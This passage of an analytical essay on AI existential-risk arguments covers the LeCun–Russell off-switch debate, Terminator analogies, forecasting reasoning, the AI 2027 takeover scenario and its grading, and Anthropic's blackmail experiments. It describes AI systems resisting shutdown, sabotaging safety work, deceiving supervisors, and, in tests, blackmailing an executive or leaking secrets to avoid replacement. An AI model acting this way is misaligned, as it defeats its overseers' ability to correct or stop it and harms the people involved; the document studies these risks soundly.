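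The insult about the fantasy world includes the checkable claim that capable engineers do not give powerful systems bad objectives. LeCun himself supplied the best evidence on it. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a platform that reaches billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Both were partly right, since competent people deployed a bad objective but were able to replace it. However, Facebook's software had no means of resisting the change, so the example provides little evidence about a system that could plan against correction.

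### Where the debate ended

Zador agreed that aligning machines' values with people's is an important and unsolved problem. He still thought that talk of killer robots distracted from more serious issues, but he allowed that "killer robots" might serve as a metaphor for all the frightening results of a powerful technology. This was a large concession, because he had co-written an essay whose title tells people not to fear the Terminator.

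LeCun listed points on which he and Russell might agree. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. They should also have an easy way to teach a machine minor corrections, much as they teach children. He accepted that designing good objectives is hard and that there would be mistakes, but not that a mistake could easily threaten humanity, because existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell replied with the example of climate change, arguing that people created corporations to maximize profit, nobody designed them to endanger the species, and fossil-fuel companies outwitted everyone else for decades.

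Russell conceded little, but he limited his claim to machines that optimize a fixed, known objective. He proposed instead to build machines that are uncertain what people want and so leave alone anything whose value they cannot judge. Bengio liked this approach. He agreed with LeCun that people have far more control over machines than over one another, since they can design a machine's objective, and he said the whole discussion was quite different from the Terminator scenarios "some people in the media are brandishing."

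LeCun described the remaining disagreement as being over the risk of inadvertently producing a system with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify and that was powerful enough to threaten humanity. This is the premise about failed correction, which does not involve a drive to dominate. The debate had moved from Skynet's motives, where the essay began, to whether engineers would catch their mistakes in time.

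The disagreement is partly about how much risk to tolerate. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of fixing misalignment and that Russell would not. If failure killed everyone, a 0.1 percent chance of it would mean an expected eight million deaths in a world of eight billion people. LeCun and Zador never gave such a figure, though, and LeCun thought any estimate was premature. He wrote that until someone had a path toward autonomous systems with real intelligence, they were "arguing about the sex of angels," a French expression for a pointless dispute.

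A comment on *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more* traces the split to working habits. Some researchers want a theory that rules out a problem in advance, others expect to solve problems as they appear, and each side trusts what it has seen work elsewhere. In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, thought nobody had significantly changed their mind. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he said they should all have debated how probable it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, or that a machine learns to seek it, and none of them did. The coffee model supports his complaint, since the robot's choice depends entirely on the sizes of *p*, *c* and *q*, and nobody in the debate estimated them for a real system.

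Bengio's position later changed. In 2019 he wrote that such machines were not imminent, but that it was not too early to start thinking about the issues. In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said, "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier," and called for a slowdown.

### LeCun's wording from 2023 to 2026

LeCun's language became harsher after ChatGPT appeared and his fellow Turing Award winners began to warn the public. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" at an event in Paris in June 2023. According to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he was speaking to the BBC at an event organized by Meta. He described AI takeover as "a projection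 of human nature on machines," a short version of the argument in the 2019 essay. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar claim, that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

In Paris LeCun also said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people. But he argued that people would stay in control, because AI would run in a data center with an off switch and people would not build a design they found unsafe. Asking how to make such AI safe, he said, was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one, and engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. This is a fair warning against designing safeguards for an unknown machine. But engineers made jets reliable partly by studying crashes, and LeCun had recalled in 2019 that early jetliners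 lost wings. The comparison assumes that people would survive AI's early failures and learn from them, which is the point in dispute.

That October he told the Financial Times that science fiction and the Terminator scenario had conditioned people to believe that machines smarter than humans would take control. In a variation on the elephant argument, he said that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, "and they were neither." Einstein's example supports the claim that intelligence and ambition are separate, but it is less relevant to instrumental convergence, because his goals did not require him to prevent others from stopping him.

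LeCun also told the newspaper that the debate on existential risk was premature until someone had a design that could rival a cat in learning. This argument about capability became more prominent in the following years. When a departing OpenAI researcher wrote in May 2024 about the urgent need to control AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field should first have some inkling of how to design a system "smarter than a house cat," according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. By October 2024 he was telling the Wall Street Journal that the threat was "complete B.S." According to TechSpot, he added that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

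His description of the models has softened a little since then. In 2023 he said they were "not capable of real reasoning." In May 2026, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called them "still not very good at reasoning." In Seoul that October, Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, he granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. That is a real limit, but a takeover argument that relies on computer networks, money and persuasion doesn't require robots that can do housework.

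AMI Labs, the company LeCun now leads, further complicates his position. In 2019 he told Russell that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that is driven by an objective and invents new strategies in the real world. AMI Labs aims to build systems that predict the effects of their actions and plan steps to reach a goal. If it succeeds, LeCun can no longer say that such machines are too far off to argue about, and his case will rest on safeguards. At the same Seoul event, according to 박, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building a jet.

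In 2026 LeCun told Axios that extinction talk was "extremely destructive" and had left a small proportion of high school students depressed. He said people should not listen to the chief executives of AI companies because they have an interest in making their products seem powerful. In October, however, he told Forlini that the same kind of warning was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." Executives may wrongly expect to gain from frightening people, but if the warnings hurt sales, self-interest doesn't explain well why they keep giving them. LeCun has a stake too, since AMI Labs offers an alternative to the language models he calls limited. None of this affects whether either side is right about the off switch.

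### Comparing the films with the argument

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the pseudonymous author skluug revisits the dialogue of the first two Terminator films. It quotes the first film's explanation that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side." In *Terminator 2*, the government removes human decisions from strategic defense, and Skynet learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. The table compares this plot with the risk argument.

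| Feature | In the films | In the risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred of humans | None stated; Skynet sees people as a threat | Not needed |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes self-aware before it fights back | Not needed; the system only has to pursue a goal and plan |
| Humanoid robots | Central to the plot | Not needed; a system could act through networks, money or people |
| Resistance to shutdown | Skynet fights back when its operators try to pull the plug | Central |
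| Military deployment | The government hands Skynet control of strategic defense | A possible route, but not a premise |
| Abilities beyond human ones | Skynet learns very fast, yet people can fight it on fairly even terms | Central; a superintelligence might leave people no chance |
| Time travel | Central to the plot | Absent |

The Terminator label wrongly attributes consciousness, humanoid robots and time travel to the argument. Consciousness probably causes the most confusion, because a viewer of *Terminator 2* could easily conclude that a machine must become conscious before it is dangerous. LeCun and Zador asked why a "sentient" AI would want to take over the world, but the coffee robot presses the button without feeling anything.

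The machines in the films don't hate humans, though many people remember them that way. LeCun and Zador did not make this mistake. They wrote that HAL attacks the crew "in an act of self-preservation." In skluug's account, HAL attacks because the crew discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would jeopardize the ship's mission. Russell's robot has the same motive, except that its goal is to fetch coffee. LeCun and Zador came close to stating instrumental convergence when they described the trope as a computer that will do whatever it must to survive, but the claim they rebutted was that AI has an evolved instinct.

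Resistance to shutdown is the most important feature that the films and the argument share. In Paris, LeCun offered the off switch as reassurance, but the operators in *Terminator 2* try to use theirs too late. The film is fiction, so it isn't evidence that a real off switch would fail. But someone who cites it to dismiss the risk is citing a story about the failure that the argument predicts.

Some people who warn about AI have moved their claims closer to the films. In 2019 Russell insisted that his coffee robot needed no survival instinct. In his 2026 interview with NDTV, he said that observation and some measurement show that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct." He also imagined machines removing the oxygen from the atmosphere so that they stop rusting, "which they would probably like." A critic who responds to the interview by naming a film is reacting to something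 Russell said, even if his coffee robot example didn't depend on it.

### Whether to use the film as a warning

Many people who warn about AI reject the comparison. On a podcast in March 2021, the host Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat was real. Piper answered that AI risk does not look much like the film, and that stories about robots that deeply loathe humanity had damaged work on the subject. In a 2018 conversation, the writer Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines "a cartoon fear." Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest advocates of work on AI risk, said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Dylan Matthews titled a Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier."

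Others make the comparison themselves. Taylor reports that Elon Musk said there was a chance that AI would "go Terminator." In a post, skluug, who claims no relevant expertise, argues that the comparison is fair and that people who reject it are fooling themselves because the film sounds silly and they don't want AI risk to sound silly too. According to skluug, this reasoning is fundamentally dishonest, though not deliberately so, and also shortsighted, because an audience that hears "it's not like Terminator" and then a description of machines wiping out humanity will suspect evasion.

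On the plot, skluug is largely right. Piper and Harris rejected a motive that Skynet does not have. Matthews relied on a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which he took to mean persuading people. Christiano later wrote that he had meant control over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this part of his scenario "really is more like Terminator." Skluug's case is weaker where it reduces the risk argument to two steps, that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. Those steps leave out why such a system would seek resources or resist correction, and LeCun disputes that it would do either.

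The post also uses asteroid preparedness as an example. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how two films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, helped win support for it in the 1990s. Ord was not optimistic about repeating that success with other risks. One reason, judging by the history he describes, may be that people had just watched a comet strike Jupiter, so the films dramatized a kind of event that astronomers had observed. Neither Piper nor skluug measured how audiences respond to the Terminator comparison, so both are guessing about whether the film recruits more people than it puts off.

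### The label with and without reasons

The 2019 essay's argument about evolution does not depend on its mentions of the film. They were still useful, because many readers assume that a clever machine would crave power, and the reference to Skynet made it clear at once that LeCun and Zador were attacking that assumption. The label was least helpful in answering a different argument. Russell's robot did not crave power, so LeCun had to stop relying on the film and discuss safeguards, off switches and defender machines, which improved the debate.

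His claim that films have conditioned people is a debunking argument. It could work against someone who worries only because they have seen *The Terminator*, but it does not weaken the coffee model, which anyone can check by hand.

Headlines often keep the label and drop the reasons. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) summarizes the Financial Times interview, but its title leaves out Einstein, the cat and machines under human control. The title also turns the risk claim into one about what robots want. A listener who hears only "that's Terminator" can fairly ask which part of the film the speaker means. The risk argument never included time travel or metal skeletons. If the speaker means the machine that won't let people switch it off, they still need to give a reason why that wouldn't happen, such as LeCun's penalty for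 pressing the button.

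## When "science fiction" is a point about evidence: scenarios and forecasts

Someone who calls an AI risk claim science fiction may mean that people believe it the way they believe a gripping story, and that nobody has given it the support a forecast needs. Critics make four arguments for this. The first is that films make a takeover easy to picture, so it feels likely. The second is that added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. The third is that the worry comes from old stories about thinking machines and would exist whatever the facts were. The fourth is that nothing that happens ever seems to count against the claim. A critic can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others.

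### Why a story feels likely

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works fairly well for everyday events, because common things are easy to remember. But films also supply examples, and screenwriters choose them for drama. Someone who has seen films in which machines hunt people can easily picture an AI takeover, and may think it likely for that reason.

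The best-known version of this argument comes from Yudkowsky, who has himself warned about the risk for decades. According to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time, people he talked to about advanced AI first brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought they treated the films like events on another planet similar to Earth, and wondered whether the same would happen here. He didn't think they took the films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the day Skynet attacks. He caught himself making the same mistake when he indignantly defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as "crippled," then remembered that the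 character had never existed.

Yudkowsky's main point is that a storyteller has to choose a single course of events, while a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest. He illustrated the difference with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent. He also quoted Bostrom's remark that films never show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, an outcome that may be far more probable than heroes beating back robots but wouldn't be much fun to watch.

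He also made the point in terms of information, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. The idea that AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is so specific that he treated it as needing about 100 bits to reach even odds. With 98 bits the odds are 1 to 4, and ten more bits bring them to 256 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth considering, and someone who got it from a film hasn't gathered that evidence.

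The same argument applies when films reassure people. Yudkowsky worried that the *Matrix* comparison makes people think of a long war between humans and robot armies, and so draws attention away from a superintelligence that would win at once. How strongly films affect expert opinion is a separate question. In Field's survey, short warnings about technology barely changed respondents' views, though reading a few paragraphs is a weak test of what a lifetime of watching films does.

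### Detail and the six-step chain

Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable, because whenever the detailed claim is true, the plain one is too. Yet detail often makes a claim more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a cause, even though it was an additional event that had to happen.

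Yudkowsky calls such additions burdensome details, and he notes that a short label like "the Matrix" hides how many of them there are.

Suppose a takeover scenario has six steps, each 70 percent likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six happening is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Because each step is more likely than not, a reader can easily conclude that the whole scenario is probable too.

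If disaster could come by any of five independent routes, each 5 percent likely, the chance of escaping all five would be 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 percent. A listener could then correctly find each story implausible and still underestimate the danger.

### Which calculation fits

The two calculations explain much of the disagreement over takeover scenarios. When Marcus asks how a machine would annihilate everyone, he treats the method as a step the argument needs. Some defenders reply that a novice will lose to a chess champion by some sequence of moves, treating any particular method as one route among many. The two sides could agree on every number and still reach different totals, because one multiplies the probabilities of required steps and the other adds up the probabilities of alternative routes.

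The risk argument has both forms. Its four premises must all be true, but there may be several ways for each to come true. Suppose a critic gives a 70 percent chance to each of three steps that would put a hostile system in charge, or 34 percent for all three. If that system had only one way to cause a catastrophe, with a 50 percent chance of success, the total would be 17 percent. With five independent ways, each at 50 percent, at least one would succeed 97 percent of the time, and the total would be 33 percent. Proving that one of the five could never work would lower the total by only about one point, while cutting one of the earlier steps from 70 to 10 percent would bring it below 5 percent. A critic therefore gains little by refuting one way of causing a catastrophe, if the ways really are independent.

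Often the routes aren't independent. Suppose all five of the 5 percent routes require a system that seeks power, and such a system has a 10 percent chance of ever existing. Each route then has a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the system exists. If the routes are otherwise independent, the total is just under 10 percent, less than half the earlier 23 percent. If they always succeed or fail together, the total is 5 percent. Someone who lists a virus, a cyberattack and a drone army may have described one route with three different weapons.

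Critics can also misuse the chain, because almost any event looks unlikely when divided into enough steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination in 2016. That one result doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is usually stronger than he or she seemed at the start, so the odds for the later stages should rise.

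Disaster can also be prevented in more than one way. Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would long depend on people, which implies that people would have many chances to stop it. If five independent safeguards each had a 50 percent chance of working, all of them would fail only about 3 percent of the time. But a system that deceived its supervisors might defeat several safeguards at once, so independence is as doubtful here as it is for the routes to disaster.

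### The worry as an inherited tale

Philip Ball gave the fullest recent version of the claim that the worry about AI comes from stories. In Prospect, he traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through "The Book of the Machines" in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. He sees *Blade Runner* and Skynet as a short step from there. He thinks the real answer to the extinction claims lies in how the industry has framed them, not in numbers or probabilities.

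Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, examines the support for the claims more closely. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball writes that he could have made up that story without any inside knowledge. He adds that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his estimate of more than 10 percent, which "seems plucked out of thin air." Ball doesn't accuse either man of bad faith. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told him that such warnings always attract coverage because they tap into primal fears.

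The history works best as a debunking argument against popular fear. *RUR* opened decades before anyone built an electronic computer, so audiences were frightened of artificial workers before there was any evidence about AI. That many people find thinking machines sinister is therefore almost no evidence of whether the machines are dangerous. Devlin's remark likewise explains why millions of people read Coxon's posts, but it doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

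The history is weaker as an explanation of what specialists believe. Hinton and Bengio had heard robot stories all their lives, but their public warnings date from the 2020s, so the stories don't explain why they changed their minds when they did. Ball's Prospect essay contains a possible explanation of the timing, although he uses it for another purpose. Anil Seth, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, suggests that people are quick to see consciousness in chatbots because chatbots handle words. If fluent machines set off old fears, researchers could have become alarmed when chatbots improved even if there was no danger. But the risk argument doesn't require a conscious machine, so Seth's explanation covers only part of the alarm.

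Ball's complaint about Hubinger's number doesn't depend on where the worry came from. Forecasters often base probabilities on judgment, and others can check the record of a forecaster who has made hundreds of them. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way. Listeners can still ask which steps or routes went into it, and Ball is right that interviewers should have asked.

### Whether anything could count against it

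Some critics suspect that believers in AI risk treat every event as confirmation, taking bad behavior by an AI system as evidence of danger and good behavior as a sign that it is hiding something. That would violate the rules of probability, because if bad behavior would raise someone's confidence in the danger, good behavior has to lower it, at least a little.

The two effects can be very unequal. Suppose someone thinks a system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. They expect a test to catch a dangerous system misbehaving 10 percent of the time, and a safe one 1 percent of the time. Catching the system should raise their estimate to 71 percent, while a clean test should lower it only to 18.5 percent. A believer can therefore reasonably treat good behavior as weak evidence, but it is unreasonable not to lower the estimate at all after many clean tests.

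Whether the charge is fair also depends on whether the claim has a date. No number of years without a catastrophe can disprove "AI will kill everyone someday", but a claim that everyone will be dead by the end of 2030 will be false if people are still alive then. A few people who warn about AI have also published dated predictions about the years before the catastrophe they expect, which others can check sooner.

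### The *AI 2027* scenario

The most detailed attempt came in April 2025 from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group called *AI 2027* its "best guess" about the coming years, and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible because it found that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague.

In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains AI agents that take over more and more of its research. During 2027 the agents improve each other until they surpass humans at every cognitive task, while China steals one of OpenBrain's models to keep up. Researchers notice signs that the AI is sabotaging work on its own safety, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.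 In the other it slows down and humanity survives. The group thought the first ending more likely.

The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described the forecast as a "detailed fictional scenario." In *AGI*, a 2025 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "an elaborate science fiction scenario" and bad fan fiction. Bender said, "It's just science fiction, right?"

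The episode also contains objections that survive without the label:

- Hanna asked for a source for the enormous computing power that OpenBrain uses to train its first agent, at a time when Microsoft and others seemed to be scaling back their data centers.
- Bender said that a computer science degree teaches testing, algorithm design and software engineering, which a program that produces plausible code has not thereby learned.
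- Hanna, who studies protest, said that 10,000 people is a small demonstration for Washington and that people march over jobs and the economy rather than against "AI."
- Bender pointed out that the president in the story calmly defers to his advisers, which didn't sound like Trump.

Kokotajlo's group brought in Scott Alexander to make the AI 2027 scenario engaging, and wrote that the fun parts were his and the boring parts its own. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the group chose the format partly because readers find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The group was deliberately using the availability effect, so a reader who feels more worried after reading the scenario has reason to discount some of that worry.

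Lifland also acknowledged that many of the story's specifics were individually unlikely, though he said the group aimed to make it as plausible as possible at that level of detail. For example, the group had to choose a particular goal for the misaligned AI, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. But he regards the outcome as "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything. On this view, the biological weapon is one of many routes to that outcome, so doubting it barely changes the overall probability. The story does depend on the systems being misaligned and on everyone deferring to them, so doubts about either are more serious objections.

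He also explained why a story that gives only the most likely events of each month would probably be wrong, though it would be easier to believe than one with surprises. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month, the story will leave it out each time. Over two years, however, the chance that at least one such event happens is 52 percent.

### The grades

The group's members graded their own predictions. The table gives some of the results they published in 2026.

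| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months between top US companies |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
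| Best Chinese models about 6 months behind | About 4 months |
| Leading company secure against criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | The graders doubt it |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how fast events were moving relative to each of the scenario's numerical predictions. They concluded in February that events were moving at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84, but they trusted this result less because nearly half the predictions concerned computing power. They also admitted that a graph they had shared in 2025 contained an error. Progress on METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete was at 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph and 104 percent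 of the pace in their corrected model.

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the rise may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench. They disclosed the omission and called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss." They also said their biggest numerical error was on public concern about AI, and wondered whether they should have measured it differently.

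The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a separate scorecard produced in April 2026 by a reader in Hamburg with no ties to the group, extracted 53 predictions from the scenario and judged 27 of them confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 could not yet be tested. Leaving out those 9, 61 percent were on schedule or better. The scorecard isn't fully independent, because the reader calibrated some grades against the group's own. It may also be generous, since the reader writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, yet only four predictions carry that grade. Predictions about security and government ran ahead of predictions about capability, which is the reverse of what someone would expect if the group had exaggerated everything.

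FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff worked on the original timelines and expected slower progress than Kokotajlo's group, also reviewed the scenario in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Its forecaster conceded that "it's hard to evaluate a story for accuracy," because nobody can count how many details were right or how close they came, and then compared passages from the scenario with news reports. Some match closely. For example, the scenario has an AI become a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had gained its ability to find software flaws in much the same way.

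Other matches are loose. In the scenario, officials and executives sideline individual employees who sympathize with AI safety. The real defense secretary labeled an entire company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked him. The forecaster saw the same political logic in both, but a reader could find matches this loose in many political thrillers. The real episode also gives some support to Bender, who had doubted that the government would behave as calmly as it does in the scenario.

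The evidence on Hanna's question about computing power is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that total computing power had grown mostly on schedule, despite the reports of companies scaling back. But they estimated that no single training run had been substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before the scenario appeared.

### What the grades leave untested

The grades mainly cover how fast AI improved and spread during 2025 and the first half of 2026. They don't yet cover the automation of AI research, the leap to superintelligence, the AI's hidden goals or the killing of nearly everyone. A reader commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes seriously wrong.

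The scenario includes a warning that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026. A critic wrote in Second Thoughts that people who expect an explosion in AI ability and people who expect a slower, more complicated course make much the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Suppose a skeptic gives the full scenario a 10 percent chance, and thinks its early predictions had a 60 percent chance of coming true if the scenario was right and a 50 percent chance if it was wrong. The success of those predictions should then raise the skeptic's estimate to about 12 percent. Lifland replied that evidence separating the two views will appear before very advanced AI arrives, though it will take care to interpret. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar problem, in which people with different expectations about human-level AI may agree on future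 benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean.

The scenario's later events depend most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the same critic noted that the group had scored this measure at only 17 percent. Kokotajlo answered that this was mostly because the group now thought the speedup in April 2025 had been lower than it believed at the time, so the estimated speedup started lower but rose about as steeply as expected. That is a reasonable reading, but it also means the scenario started from an overestimate of its most important measure.

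The group's forecasts did change with the evidence. According to FutureSearch, in 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their dates for AI that can replace the best programmers because progress disappointed them, and in April 2026 they brought the dates forward by about a year and a half, mainly because the length of coding tasks AI could complete had begun to double about every four months. People who treated every event as confirmation would have had no reason to push the dates back. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes later grading harder, because its forecasts now apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a milestone arrives late, graders will have to decide whether the forecasters were wrong or somebody slowed the work down.

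Kokotajlo's earlier record also deserves some weight. In 2021 he published a forecast for the following five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right, apart from errors such as the date of US limits on chip exports and a wave of AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. Also, when many people make forecasts, some will do well by luck, and readers will hear mostly about those.

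One critic answered the scenario with his own forecast. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), he called the group's predictions "way off" and put his own on record, since he realized that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count otherwise. He predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. People could disagree about what counts as "particularly scary," but they can compare his forecast with the scenario when grading the predictions, which they can't do with the podcast's jokes.

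### Fiction that came true and fiction that didn't

An accurate comparison with fiction is not evidence that a claim is false. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described atomic bombs dropped from aircraft. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. In 1933 newspapers reported that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard soon worked out that neutrons might set off a chain reaction. Wells had also written about armored fighting vehicles in 1903, thirteen years before the British army used tanks.

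But H. G. Wells also wrote about a time machine, an invisible man and a metal that blocks gravity, none of which exists. In Jules Verne's 1865 novel, three men are launched toward the moon from Florida, as NASA's astronauts were a century later, but Verne's are fired from a giant gun, which would have crushed them at once. Verne was right about the general idea and wrong about the method, as one would expect, because each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true in full.

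In 1932 the label "science fiction" fit the atomic bomb and the gravity-blocking metal equally well. They differed because Szilard could name a physical process for the bomb, and by 1939 experimenters had shown that splitting uranium released the neutrons this process needed, while no one found a process for the metal. The label also fits hopeful claims. Ball applies the same skepticism to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. A reader who dismisses extinction because it resembles a novel should dismiss his forecast too.

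### Telling a forecast from a story

A text can have characters and a plot and still contain a forecast, while a sober report may contain none. These features help to tell them apart:

- The forecaster gives a probability and says what else might happen.
- The forecaster fixes the dates and measures before the outcome is known.
- The forecaster names in advance an observation that would lower the estimate, and lowers it if that observation comes.
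- Readers can tell which steps the conclusion needs and which details are there for color.
- Someone who disagrees would expect different results over the same period.
- People other than the forecaster do the grading, and the misses stay on the list.

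## When "science fiction" is a point about evidence: staged tests and real incidents

Some of the best-known evidence for AI risk claims comes from laboratory tests, and a few of these tests read like film scripts. A language model learns by predicting how texts continue, and its training text includes many stories in which a computer turns on its owners. If researchers put a model in a similar scene, it may simply write another such story, just as it would write a murder if asked to finish a murder mystery. A critic who calls the result science fiction may mean that the model was playing a part, so the test is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

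Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether a model's bad behavior depends on how the scene is set, which character the model takes itself to be, and what stories it trained on.

### The blackmail experiments

The most famous of these scenes comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. A model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email at a fictional firm, with instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the firm is changing direction and will replace it that afternoon with a system that has opposite goals. It also learns that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him, though it has no instructions to do so.

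Anthropic's researchers deliberately removed the model's other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of their own models more likely to misbehave. Then they ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies.

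They varied two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the firm's plans. In another scenario, the model could leak secret blueprints to a rival firm that shared its goal. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which each one misbehaved.

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, threat of replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
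|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When neither pressure was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the documents in one of 100 runs. Finding out about an affair was therefore not enough to lead a model to blackmail.

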